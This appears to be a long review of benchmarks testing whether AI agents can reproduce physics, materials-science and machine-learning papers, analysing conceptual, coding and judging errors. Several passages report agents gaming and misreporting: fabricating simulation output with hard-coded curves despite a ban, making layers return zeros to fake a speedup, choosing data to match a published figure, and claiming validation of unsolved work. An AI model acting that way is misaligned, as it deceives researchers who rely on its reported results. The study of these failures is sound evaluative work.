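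[−∇·(ħ²/2*m*\*)∇ + *U* + spin–orbit term] φᵢ = εᵢφᵢ

for the state φᵢ and energy εᵢ of each particle. It then calculates a new density from the states, ρ = Σ|φᵢ|², and repeats the process until the density stops changing. The effective mass *m*\* describes how the surrounding matter changes a particle's response to a push, and it changes with the density too.

The agent solved a simpler equation, for a single particle in a fixed potential. The total binding energies and nuclear sizes came out reasonably well, probably because they only require a potential of about the right depth and width. The energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV (millions of electronvolts), against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. The effective mass alone can cause errors of this size. For a particle in a box, the gaps between energy levels are proportional to 1/*m*, so an effective mass of 0.7 times the normal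 mass widens a gap from 20 MeV to 29 MeV.

This is also a conceptual error by the test used so far, since the program solved the equation the agent gave it. It is harder to tell whether the agent misread the paper or took a shortcut it thought was good enough, as it was with o3's choice of evidence formula. Either way, the simplification was a bad one because it left out the effects that determine the energies the task asked for. The agent could easily have taken the good values for size and binding energy as evidence that its model was sound.

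Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, describe two more cases that are harder to classify. Claude Sonnet 4 had to simulate the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between sites that can hold at most two each, on a pair of connected chains at half-filling, or one electron per site on average. With one scaffold, it produced a script with the wrong number of electrons. With another, the script had faulty hopping terms that made the Hamiltonian, the operator for the system's energy, non-Hermitian. Hermitian operators have real eigenvalues, and hopping terms are normally Hermitian because each hop is paired with its reverse. Both scripts ran without errors. Deng and colleagues call both failures physical misunderstandings. That is plausible for the number of electrons if the agent misunderstood half-filling,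 but the non-Hermitian Hamiltonian was probably unintended, so the second mistake looks more like faulty code.

Newer models still make substitutions of this kind, though less often. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests models on questions about quantum field theory, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7 percent. Errors in the underlying physics were common among weaker models and rare among stronger ones. When stronger models failed, they sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for, or calculated a different quantity. The study counts only wrong physics as conceptual error, but these mistakes fit the broader definition used here and resemble the errors in the lattice and nuclear tasks.

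### The right equation with a mistake in the code

PRBench requires agents to describe the method in writing as well as program it, which makes it easier to tell what they intended. One task was to simulate strong-field ionization, in which a laser pulse distorts the electric field of an atom so much that an electron can tunnel out. The agent described the equations for the electron's path correctly, but its code reversed the condition that decides when tunneling happens, so the simulation left out the main ways for the electron to escape. This is an implementation error, because the agent's description contradicts its program.

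Another agent had to reconstruct a very short laser pulse from its spectrum using a Fourier transform. Standard Fourier routines require the zero point at the start of a list of numbers, while physicists usually put it in the middle. The agent forgot to call `fftshift`, which swaps the two halves of the list, so the pulse appeared 500 femtoseconds before time zero and the part of the output that should have contained it was almost empty. Adding the call would have fixed this but would not have reproduced the result, because the agent had also overestimated two parameters that describe how the pulse's frequency changes over time, by factors of 20 and 62.

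In a third task, on how a material responds to a disturbance, a missing factor of *i* (the square root of −1) in one term turned every result in the table into "not a number", so the failure was at least visible.

Such slips have probably become rarer since March. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, September 2026) gave agents 50 tasks on simulating fluids, solids and grains, and specified the equations, grid, boundary conditions and stopping criteria. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 50 right in a single attempt each, including complete simulators with several stages. Qwen3.8-Max got 52 percent right. The agents had at most an hour, and the tasks use well-established methods, so a research paper may still be harder to program. But when somebody else has made the scientific decisions, writing correct code no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the best models.

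### Wrong results that raise no error

A paper often leaves out some of the decisions behind a calculation. It may not give the starting values, the grid spacing, the number of terms kept, or the criterion for deciding that the result had settled. Qiu and colleagues excluded papers that omit essential details, but smaller gaps remained. They found that agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice instead of working out what would fit the paper.

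In several PRBench tasks, agents' calculations converged on a wrong solution because of a poor starting point, an unsuitable step size, or a failure to follow the right branch of solutions. A simple model of a magnet shows how the starting point can cause this. Suppose the magnetization *m* has to satisfy *m* = tanh(2*m*). A program can solve this by starting with a guess, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If it starts at 0.5, it settles at about 0.96, which describes a magnetized material. If it starts at zero, a natural default, it stays there, because tanh(0) = 0. Zero is a valid solution of the equation, but it describes a material that is not magnetized, and more iterations or higher precision would not change the result.

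The agents could see the published figures, though. A researcher who found no magnetization where the paper shows strong magnetization would suspect the starting value. According to Qiu and colleagues, agents almost never reasoned backward from a strange result to its cause. In one task on electromagnetic fields, the programs ran to completion but produced no output. The agents also rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

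Errors that stop a program are easier to deal with because an agent can see them. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls errors that an agent can see loud and those it can't see silent. In a task on how far lithium ions travel through a material, all five runs with the basic set-up contained silent errors and would have returned plausible but incorrect results. In a task on depositing copper, runs with stronger models had two loud errors and no silent ones. Both loud errors would have caused a crash before the data were complete, giving the agent a chance to recover.

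Asking an agent to check its work may not help if the agent relies on the same mistaken belief when it checks. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend wrong simulations with sophisticated, consistent arguments and answer further questions only with more justification. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists corrections that break working parts of a simulation, as well as set-ups whose components are each valid but should not be used together.

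Deng and colleagues tried to solve the problem with physics-based checks. In their system, one agent writes the simulation in separate blocks, a second tests the code, and a third alters the script to create cases where a physical principle determines the outcome. The system then increases the precision until the result stops changing. It did better than simple scaffolds with all four of the older models they tested. However, it relied partly on human knowledge, since the third agent also compares each script with a list of requirements the researchers wrote by hand. In the magnet example, a check against a known magnetized case would have exposed the wrong solution, but increasing the precision would not have.

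### Invented data

Some PRBench agents abandoned the simulation and made up the output. In the typical sequence Qiu and colleagues describe, the agent writes a plausible program, runs into errors or slow calculations, and then fills the required files with numbers from a rough formula, a hand-fitted curve or values typed into the code.

The clearest example involves the density-matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for simulating chains of quantum particles. A chain of *N* spins, each pointing up or down, has 2^*N* possible configurations, or more than a trillion for 40 spins. DMRG divides the chain in two and keeps only the states of each part that matter most for describing the whole chain. It first builds the chain a few spins at a time, a stage called the warmup, and then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the choice of states.

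The agent's program had all of these parts in name. But the function for the sweeps only repeated the warmup, and the figure scripts did not use the simulation and instead drew exponential decay curves with constants the agent had hard-coded. For several figures, the resulting data were wrong by orders of magnitude. The files had the right format, so someone who looked only at them would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

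On the same task, agents that could not get DMRG to work often switched to exact diagonalization, which uses every configuration. This method is legitimate for short chains, but a full matrix for 16 spins has 65,536 rows and columns and takes up about 34 gigabytes, at least four times the memory available. The switch was a bad choice of method, whereas the invented curves were fabrication, which an agent could commit even if it fully understood DMRG.

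The instructions prohibited made-up output. Qiu and colleagues think agents gradually lost track of this rule during long runs. That is possible, but an agent that remembered the rule and broke it to finish the task would leave much the same files.

### Much better results with established software

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, reported much better results with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents reproduced 111 papers that use Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from the behavior of their electrons. Of 571 numerical claims, the agents matched 75.8 percent to within 5 percent and 83.2 percent to within 10 percent. The median difference was 0.9 percent.

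The two studies measure different things. Huang's agents used Quantum ESPRESSO, which already implements the physics, so they only had to choose settings, such as the approximation for how electrons interact, and run the calculations in the right order. This left them few opportunities to omit a factor of *i* and made it difficult to replace the method with a textbook exercise.

The agents also chose which claims to attempt within a budget of two to four hours, and the score leaves out the claims they declared out of scope. A PRBench agent would lose points for skipping a difficult figure. A margin of 5 percent is also generous for some quantities. In a group of 24 papers that report the spacing of atoms in a crystal, 62 of 63 values fell within that margin, but common approximations usually give spacings that differ by only a percent or two, so an agent could use the wrong one and still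 pass. About nine in ten of the 111 papers were reproduced at least qualitatively, but only 6 got the top grade, which requires every attempted claim to match within the agent's own stated tolerance.

Even so, the study is good evidence that agents can connect a paper's method to a correct calculation. In some cases, its agents also investigated a number that looked wrong, which Qiu and colleagues rarely saw. One paper reported that an effect of electron spin separates two energy levels in tungsten disulfide by 571 millielectronvolts. The agent got 429. It had reproduced the paper's value for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, to within 2 percent, which suggested that its general approach was sound. It attributed the discrepancy to the paper's simplified description of the tungsten atom. Experiments give 400 to 410, much closer to the agent's value.

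The agents raised 88 such concerns about 47 of the papers without being asked to look for faults. By Huang's count, 85 of the 88 (96.6 percent) appeared only after the agent had run a calculation. A language model that classified the same concerns without seeing Huang's labels judged that the agent had already stated more of them while reading, which lowered the share to 71.6 percent. Both figures suggest that running a calculation gives an agent something to check its reading against, though neither shows that the calculation caused the agent to notice a problem.

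A longer study covered a single paper on transistors made from one-atom-thick layers of arsenic or antimony. The agent predicted that a more accurate value for the material's band gap would make the transistor switch more sharply. The new calculation gave a band gap 69 percent larger, but the transistor switched less sharply, and the agent recorded that its prediction had been wrong.

The same study also contains a conceptual error that calculation did not prevent. The agent computed the frequencies of a vibration that bends the sheet of atoms. For long waves, the frequency should be roughly ω = *cq*², where *q* is larger for shorter waves. The agent fitted a straight line through three computed points and extended it to *q* = 0, where it found a frequency of −22 (in the units physicists use for vibrations). A negative frequency normally suggests that a structure is unstable, but a straight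 line through two points on the curve *cq*², at *q*₁ and *q*₂, always meets the axis at −*cq*₁*q*₂, which is negative even for a stable sheet. The lowest computed frequency was also smaller than the numerical error in the calculation. The agent carried out the fit as intended but misinterpreted the result. A human reviewer found the problem by reading the text.

Huang's agents had another weakness that better software would not automatically fix. In the records of 51 working sessions, no agent ever opened a figure it had made, saw a problem and remade the figure.

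### What a high methodology score measures

The best PRBench agent scored 78 for methodology and 21 for data. It may have understood the physics but programmed it badly, or it may have restated the method without understanding it. The agent had access to the paper throughout, so an accurate description of the equations may reflect only careful reading.

The individual failures support both explanations. The agent that reversed the tunneling condition had probably understood the method, because one correction would have made its code match its description. The agent that read the string tension as a hopping parameter could name the theory and write down its equations, but it did not know what one of the paper's symbols meant. A single methodology score can't distinguish these two cases. In a more demanding test, the agent would have to predict, before running anything, how the result should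 change if one term were removed. The nuclear agent, for example, would have had to say what happens to the individual energies without the loop.

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the failures of newer models. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of them. Low scores on some other physics tests came from the tests themselves. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). One of those researchers argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter.

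*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this view. Its 56 tasks come from physicists' own research, and the agent gets a research question instead of a paper, so it has to choose the method itself. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4 percent of its runs. That score can't be compared with PRBench's, because the tasks don't test reproduction and a run also has to produce an acceptable manuscript. The researchers and the tasks' creators read all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra to find out why runs failed. They found a lack of rigor in 48 percent of the failures and a lack of expert intuition in 34 percent (a run could have both), and wrong physics was not the main reason. They labeled only two of the 168 runs as containing fabricated evidence.

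Some of these failures closely resemble those in PRBench. In a task on pulsar timing, agents applied a standard threshold without checking whether it suited the case. In other tasks, agents tested their results with methods that relied on the same wrong assumptions, so the tests could not fail. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, agents kept the wrong sign convention and adjusted other parameters to compensate. They then claimed to have validated the model, although they had listed the problem as unsolved in their own appendix.

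## Materials science: judging whether an output supports the paper's claim

After a simulation finishes, someone has to judge whether its output supports the paper's claim. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. (This is a different project from Huang's study of 111 Quantum ESPRESSO papers.) For 11 of the claims, AutoMat tests this judgment separately by giving the agent the finished output, so that it only has to analyze it.

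### Three types of task

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the field chose claims that were important to a paper's conclusions and that a calculation could check. For each claim, they wrote the steps of a correct reproduction, which the agent never sees. Some of AutoMat's creators had written source papers, so they could supply details that the papers leave out. The claims are less varied than their total suggests, because at least 31 come from a single paper, according to *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark in the same field.

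In 33 tasks, the agent has to work out the procedure from the paper, sometimes with a few example files. In 41 others, it also gets custom code, data or a trained model that the reproduction depends on. The remaining 11 are the interpretation tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested Claude Code with three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5), Codex with GPT-5.4, and their own structured agent, which also used Sonnet 4.6. Each run had up to 72 hours and 96 processor cores. An LLM judge then compared the agent's trace and files with the specialist's steps and scored the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as success.

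Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53 percent of the claims and GPT-5.4, the weakest, on 23 percent. With supplied code or data, success ranged from 37 to 71 percent. From the paper alone, it was close to zero for every agent except Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6 had the top rate on both of the other task types, its overall score implies that it succeeded on about a third of the paper-only claims:

(0.53 × 85 − 0.71 × 41 − 0.45 × 11) / 33 ≈ 0.33.

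Huang and colleagues' project page shows an earlier figure of 8.3 percent. That figure probably leaves some runs out, because 8.3 percent of 33 claims is not a whole number.

The scores are probably low partly because, as in physics, papers leave out settings and agents fall back on defaults. To assess reading separately from execution, Huang and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 inspect the paper and files without running anything. The judge gave the model 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claim but 3.83 for recovering the right parameters. On 28 of the 85 claims, the model scored high for understanding and low for method. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is recovering and running the procedure, not understanding the claim. That is plausible, but a high score for understanding may reflect only careful reading, as in PRBench, and nobody compared the judge's scores with specialists'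 scores on this test.

### Interpreting finished outputs

The interpretation tasks remove most of the practical obstacles, because the agent doesn't have to set up a long simulation or risk running out of time waiting for one. It has to decide which quantity is relevant to the claim, extract it from the files, and judge whether its value agrees with the paper.

Success rates on these tasks ranged from 36 to 45 percent, or 4 to 5 of 11 claims. The agents performed almost equally here, although the best had nearly twice the success rate of the worst when code or data came with the task. If running simulations had been the only problem, the agents should have done much better on finished ones.

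An agent that understands the concepts can still fail these tasks, because its analysis code may have bugs and the paper may not report every choice the analysis involves. The output of a molecular dynamics simulation, for example, lists the positions of atoms over time. To count the crystal grains in a metal from these positions, a researcher has to decide how large a tilt between neighboring regions marks a boundary. Suppose five regions lie in a row, with tilts of 3, 7, 12 and 30 degrees between neighbors. A threshold of 5 degrees gives four grains, and a threshold of 15 degrees gives two. An agent that gets two when the paper reports four may have misunderstood what a grain is, or it may have had to guess the threshold because the paper didn't give it.

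Eleven claims is also a small sample. For an agent that succeeds on 5 of 11, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 17 to 77 percent, which includes the 71 percent that the best agent achieved with supplied code or data. AutoMat therefore doesn't establish that interpreting results is harder than producing them.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They carried out demanding simulations in advance and gave agents the results in 29 tasks. They graded the answers with fixed rules rather than a judge, usually by checking that each number was within 10 percent of the researchers' own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 79.3 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 96.6 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 96.6 or 100 percent depending on the scaffold.

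Better models probably explain part of the difference from AutoMat, but the tasks also require less. Their prompts specify the quantities to report, whereas an AutoMat agent gets a claim and has to decide what would support it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46 of 52 tasks whether or not the prompts included advice on method. But even the prompts without that advice specified the quantities, so the researchers had already decided what counted as evidence.

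Agents had more trouble when they judged output from their own simulations. In one of the longer tasks, they calculated how strongly the magnetic atoms in chromium nitride influence one another. An intermediate step describes the electrons with Wannier functions, which should each be concentrated in a small region. The program prints their spread, a measure of how far they extend. In 9 of the 15 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent had chosen unsuitable settings for this step. In these runs, either the spread was 105 to 215 square ångströms, compared with 25 to 28 in successful runs, or part of the calculation had not converged. The agent's own output showed the problem each time, but the agent went on to the next step, and some final values were wrong by as much as 116 percent.

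The finished outputs in the 29 analysis tasks came from simulations that the researchers had already run and checked, so a high score on those tasks is only weak evidence that an agent would notice a bad simulation. The newest models seem to handle the longer tasks much better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 of their runs on these longer tasks with full guidance, and 21 of 24 with less guidance.

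### The right accuracy on the wrong samples

One AutoMat run shows how an agent can misjudge a result even when its number matches the paper's. The claim, AUTOMAT-0007, comes from a study of alloys that combine several heat-resistant metals. A neural network predicts eight numbers that describe an alloy's phases, the structures that can form within it. A prediction counts as correct only if all eight numbers are within 0.07 of the true values. The paper reports an accuracy of about 0.89 for test samples with a temperature *T* between 1,250 and 1,450.

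The data file stores temperature in its last input column as a rescaled number *x*, where

*T* = 1041*x* + 850.

The samples in question are therefore those with *x* between 0.384 and 0.576.

The agent loaded the correct network and applied the accuracy rule correctly. To find the temperature, it searched 35 input columns for a plausible one and wrongly chose column 18. It then tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60, 0.38 to 0.58 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the combination whose accuracy was closest to the published one. This gave an accuracy of 0.8894 on 8,411 samples.

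The range from 0.38 to 0.58 would have been almost right in the correct column, where it corresponds to temperatures from 1,246 to 1,454. The agent applied it to column 18, which holds a different variable. The code did what the agent intended, so the error is conceptual. The agent treated the match with 0.89 as a sign that it had found the right samples, but it had used 0.89 to choose those samples.

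This match would be weak evidence even if the agent had guessed the right column. If the network is about 89 percent accurate on the whole test set, its accuracy on almost any large group of samples will be close to the published figure. The agent could have checked this by calculating the accuracy for all samples and for those outside its chosen range. If the supplied files didn't identify the temperature column, the agent could also have reported that it was guessing.

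The judge identified the problem and gave the run 2 out of 5 for scientific rigor. Its overall score was still 4, "mostly reproduced", so the run counts toward AutoMat's success rate. Other runs with conceptual errors may count toward it too.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, specialists scored 40 of the runs without seeing its verdicts. Each specialist scored runs based on a paper they had written. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size:

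κ = 1 − (observed squared differences) / (squared differences expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The squared differences in the published scores add up to 33. If the judge and the specialists had each assigned their scores to the runs at random, the expected total would be about 106, so κ = 1 − 33/106 = 0.69. Agreement was highest for interpretation tasks, at 0.83, and lowest for work from the paper alone, at 0.59, though each of these figures comes from 15 runs or fewer.

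The judge is more reliable at telling success from failure than the 0.69 suggests. Specialists gave 15 of the 40 runs a score of 4 or 5, and the judge gave such a score to 13 of those 15 and no others. Most of the serious disagreements were over failed runs, including five that the specialist scored 3 and the judge scored 1. According to Huang and colleagues, specialists know how hard these calculations are to reproduce and tend to give more credit for partial progress. So AutoMat's success rates are probably about right by the specialists' standards, or slightly low.

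The judge also labeled the reasons for each failure. The table shows the percentage of each agent's runs that received each of the main labels. A run can have several labels.

| Agent | Mean score (1–5) | Incomplete procedure | Methodological deviation | Execution failure | Overconfident assessment | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 47.1 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
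| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.12 | 51.8 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 20.0 | 9.4 |
| Structured agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.92 | 58.8 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 2.75 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 2.44 | 65.9 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

These labels are less reliable than the scores. On 73 runs that specialists also labeled, the two sets of labels matched exactly only 47.9 percent of the time, and the average F1 was 0.61. Often more than one label fits a run. In AUTOMAT-0028, the agent needed three pseudopotentials, files that stand in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons. It assumed that the cesium and lead files were version 1.4, like the bromine file, but they were version 1, so its downloads failed and it declared the task impossible. Huang and colleagues call this a methodological deviation, but "incomplete procedure" would fit as well, because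 the agent never ran a calculation.

For this reason, the researchers use the labels only to describe overall trends. Mistakes in individual labels may partly cancel out in a total, but not if the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly. Agreement was much higher for the structured agent (an F1 of 0.82) than for GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 (both under 0.5), which makes comparisons between agents doubtful. The safest conclusion is that incomplete procedures were the most common problem, since they ranked first for all five agents.

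Many of those incomplete runs may involve no misunderstanding of the science. In AUTOMAT-0037, the agent had to simulate an extra bromine atom moving through a crystal of 160 atoms. It correctly noticed that the supplied files had 159 atoms, and so described a crystal with a missing atom rather than an extra one. But it gave up in less than nine minutes without building the structures it needed. "Methodological deviation" is closer to conceptual error, but it covers deliberate shortcuts as well as mistaken beliefs.

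Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of error more directly. Of 50 failed runs by three models on their longer tasks, they attribute 16 to a wrong physical choice and 22 to a correct choice that the agent implemented wrongly. Most of the others ran out of time.

### Does a structured workflow help?

Huang and colleagues built their structured agent to make runs more orderly. It first reads the materials and writes a plan, without being able to change any files. It then prepares the software, and an ordinary program runs the planned steps in order. If a step fails, a new session of the model decides whether to retry it, change the command, skip it or stop, with at most three attempts. Another session compares the results with the claim.

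The structured agent was no more successful than Claude Code when both used Sonnet 4.6. They got the same score on 44.7 percent of claims, and neither had a clear advantage on the rest. The judge labeled fewer of the structured agent's runs overconfident but more of them execution failures. Claude Code could respond to problems as they came up, which probably helped when a calculation needed repeated repairs.

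The structured agent scored slightly higher for scientific rigor (p = 0.038 in a one-sided test for improvement, p = 0.076 in a two-sided test). The researchers found no significant difference in the four other aspects of the work they compared. If the five tests were independent and structure had no effect, there would still be about a 23 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports far better results with a different workflow. The agent lists every claim it has to reproduce and records the code, settings and passages of the paper behind each result. It can't mark a claim as reproduced until automatic checks have found all the required records. In 12 runs on four papers, without the original code, the agents matched all 158 targets they had listed.

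Hans and Bilionis did not run the same agents without the workflow, so the workflow may not be the reason for the high score. The agents also chose their own targets and match criteria, and both varied between runs on the same paper. Such a workflow would have required the agent in AUTOMAT-0007 to justify using column 18 in writing. The result could still have passed if the agent's criterion had been an accuracy close to 0.89.

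## Machine-learning papers: running the wrong experiment and not checking the result

Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, and sometimes the trained model, so an agent reproducing their work may only have to run what they released. It can still run the wrong experiment, because a repository may hold several versions of a model, and a script may offer dozens of settings, with only one combination producing the number in the paper.

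RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026, tests agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance from the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-recognition model, the result is an accuracy of 79.42 percent on a set of satellite images. The researchers give the agent this number, but the agent has to work out from the paper which settings produced it. Unless the paper states a tolerance, a result within 5 percent counts as a match, so for SharpZO anything from about 75.4 to 83.4 percent would pass. For 35 of the papers, the agent has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold instead.

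The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released. In the Run tier, the agent gets code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In the Retrain tier, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first. In the Reimplement tier, the authors released no code. Four agents each tried every paper once, and the LLM judge confirmed 73 of the 400 runs as reproductions.

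| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | Mean score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 3.03 |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates probably understate what the best agents could do at the time. With one run per paper, small differences mean little. DeepSeek's fall from 41 to 27 percent could be due to chance, but its fall from 41 to 12 percent is too large for that.

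### Nine ways for a run to end

A language model read each run's trace and the judge's verdict, then gave the run one of nine labels. The table puts the agents in two groups, those with lower mean scores (Qwen and MiniMax) and those with higher ones (DeepSeek and Muse Spark).

| Main outcome | All runs | Two weaker agents | Two stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 | 23 | 49 |
| Ran the right experiment, result outside tolerance | 76 | 23 | 53 |
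| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Measured the wrong released model or data | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Could not build the software | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| No label | 28 | 12 | 16 |

Conceptual errors are most likely in three of these groups: wrong experiments, wrong models or data, and unchecked rebuilds. Together they make up 147 runs, or 37 percent, but not all of these runs involve conceptual errors. An unchecked rebuild may contain a misreading of the paper or an ordinary bug, and since the agent didn't check its work, we can't tell which from the label. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers compared 16 of the records behind them with the traces, they found one record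 that its trace did not support.

The stronger agents had far fewer practical failures. Build problems and runs that ended without a number fell from 44 to 11. Unchecked rebuilds fell by more than half, though MiniMax alone accounts for 27 of the 63. Wrong experiments fell only from 27 to 19, which could easily be chance, and measurements of the wrong model or data didn't fall at all. This may be partly because an agent has to get the software working before it can measure the wrong thing. Qwen had 19 runs that ended without a number, so it had fewer chances to make that mistake.

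### Running the wrong experiment

Qwen3.6-27B misidentified its own result in a run on TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of cities. The paper measures the optimality gap, the percentage by which a route is longer than the best one. On 16 maps of 5,000 cities, it reports a gap of 3.25 percent without an optional component called MVDF and 2.86 percent with it. The agent had to reproduce the 3.25 percent gap.

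The paper's script has a common Python bug. It uses `bool` to convert the text of a setting to true or false, but Python treats any non-empty text as true, so `--MVDF False` switches MVDF on. The agent tried both settings, got a gap of 2.8574 percent each time, and correctly worked out why. One step later, it read in the paper that the gap without MVDF was 3.25 percent and wrote that it was running without MVDF. It treated its 2.86 percent as an improvement on 3.25 and reported a successful reproduction, although the paper gives 2.86 percent as the result with MVDF.

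The bug is the authors' implementation error. The agent made its conceptual error afterward, when it matched its number to the wrong version of the method even though it had just found the explanation.

Muse Spark 1.2 also accepted a result that was better than the published one. The paper in question trains a neural network in a compressed form and adapts a standard technique, momentum, to suit that form. The target was an accuracy of 79.01 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with the network compressed by 94.35 percent. The authors released no code, so the agent wrote the momentum rule itself:

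*v* ← (1 − γ)*v* − λ*g*, then *w* ← *w* + λ*v*.

*w* is the weights, *g* the gradient (how the error changes with each weight), *v* the velocity carried over from earlier steps, γ the friction and λ the learning rate. After two passes through the data, accuracy was 11.8 percent, barely better than guessing. A standard optimizer reached 83.3 percent in the same test. The agent switched to that optimizer, trained ordinary compressed layers, got 89.26 percent, and reported beating the target by ten points. The judge gave it zero because it had trained the baseline that the paper argues against.

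Salunkhe and colleagues say that the literal rule diverged, but the agent's code suggests that it may have learned too slowly instead. The literal rule multiplies the gradient by λ twice, while the standard optimizer does so once. With equal momentum, the two take identical steps if the literal rule's λ² equals the standard optimizer's λ. The agent ran the standard optimizer with a λ of 0.001, so the literal rule would have needed a λ of about 0.03 to match it. If the agent used 0.001 for both, the literal rule's steps were a thousand times too small. A later run with the literal rule reached 20.5 percent after 20 passes, which also looks more like slow learning than divergence.

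In other runs with this label, the agent knowingly took shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to test one of several methods in a paper on the inner workings of language models, but chose a different one because it was "the cleanest to implement". MiniMax-M2.7 had to show that replacing some of a model's attention layers with a simpler calculation makes the model faster. When the faithful version wasn't fast enough, the agent made those layers return zeros and later admitted that this skipped the calculation it was supposed to time.

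In one case the label is doubtful, because the agent seems to have done what the task asked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model of CQ-DINO, an object detector, and got an average precision of 46.3 percent, exactly the published figure. The judge scored the run 4 out of 10 because the benchmark's description of the target refers to training the model for 24 epochs, or passes through the data. But the agent never saw that description, and it had been instructed to evaluate a released model, not retrain it, if the headline result came from such an evaluation. The benchmark's estimate of the compute needed, 0.64 GPU-hours, also fits an evaluation much better than 24 epochs of training.

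### Measuring the wrong released model

Authors often release several checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that differ in size or training, and a number from the wrong one may look reasonable. In one run by Muse Spark 1.2, the judge confirmed a reproduction, but the labeling model found that the number came from a related checkpoint, not the intended one. The table therefore has 72 reproductions instead of 73.

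This kind of error is partly due to the files the original authors released. For seven of the papers, Salunkhe and colleagues found that the released model's description or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. An agent then has to notice the conflict and decide which source describes the published experiment.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled a similar problem well with TabDPT, a model for tabular data. The newest version of the code loads a later checkpoint than the one in the paper, so running it would have measured a different model. The agent went back to the last release that used the paper's checkpoint. That release crashed on the five datasets with more than ten classes, so the agent fixed the bug and tested the fix on all five. Its four results were all within 0.002 of the paper's.

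### Rebuilding a method without checking it

When an agent implements a method from scratch, the paper usually contains numbers that the agent can use to check its work before it gets to the final result. The most useful is often the score of the baseline, the simpler method that the authors compare theirs with. An agent that can't reproduce the baseline score has a problem in its data, training or measurement, and that problem will probably affect its results for the new method too.

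MiniMax-M2.7 tried to reproduce a paper on recognizing images when some classes have far fewer examples than others. The paper reports 61.4 percent for the baseline and 65.9 percent for the new method, a gain of 4.5 points. The agent's baseline reached only 54.2 percent, which is 7.2 points below the paper's. Because this shortfall was larger than the gain being tested, the set-up couldn't be trusted to test the claim. The agent continued anyway, and its version of the new method scored 40.8 percent. It had written its baseline next to the paper's in its notes, so it had made the comparison but didn't act on it.

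Agents were told to rebuild a method only if they could validate it against something the authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this when it replaced a component of Default MoE, a method for training language models, that would not run on its hardware. Training with the replacement produced invalid numbers. The agent compared the two components on a small input and found that "true" meant "ignore this word" in one and "use this word" in the other. After it reversed the values, the replacement gave the same training losses as the original component, which ruled it out as a source of error.

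The same agent was less careful on another paper, where it checked a handwritten replacement on a single example. The judge disqualified that run.

### What successful runs did

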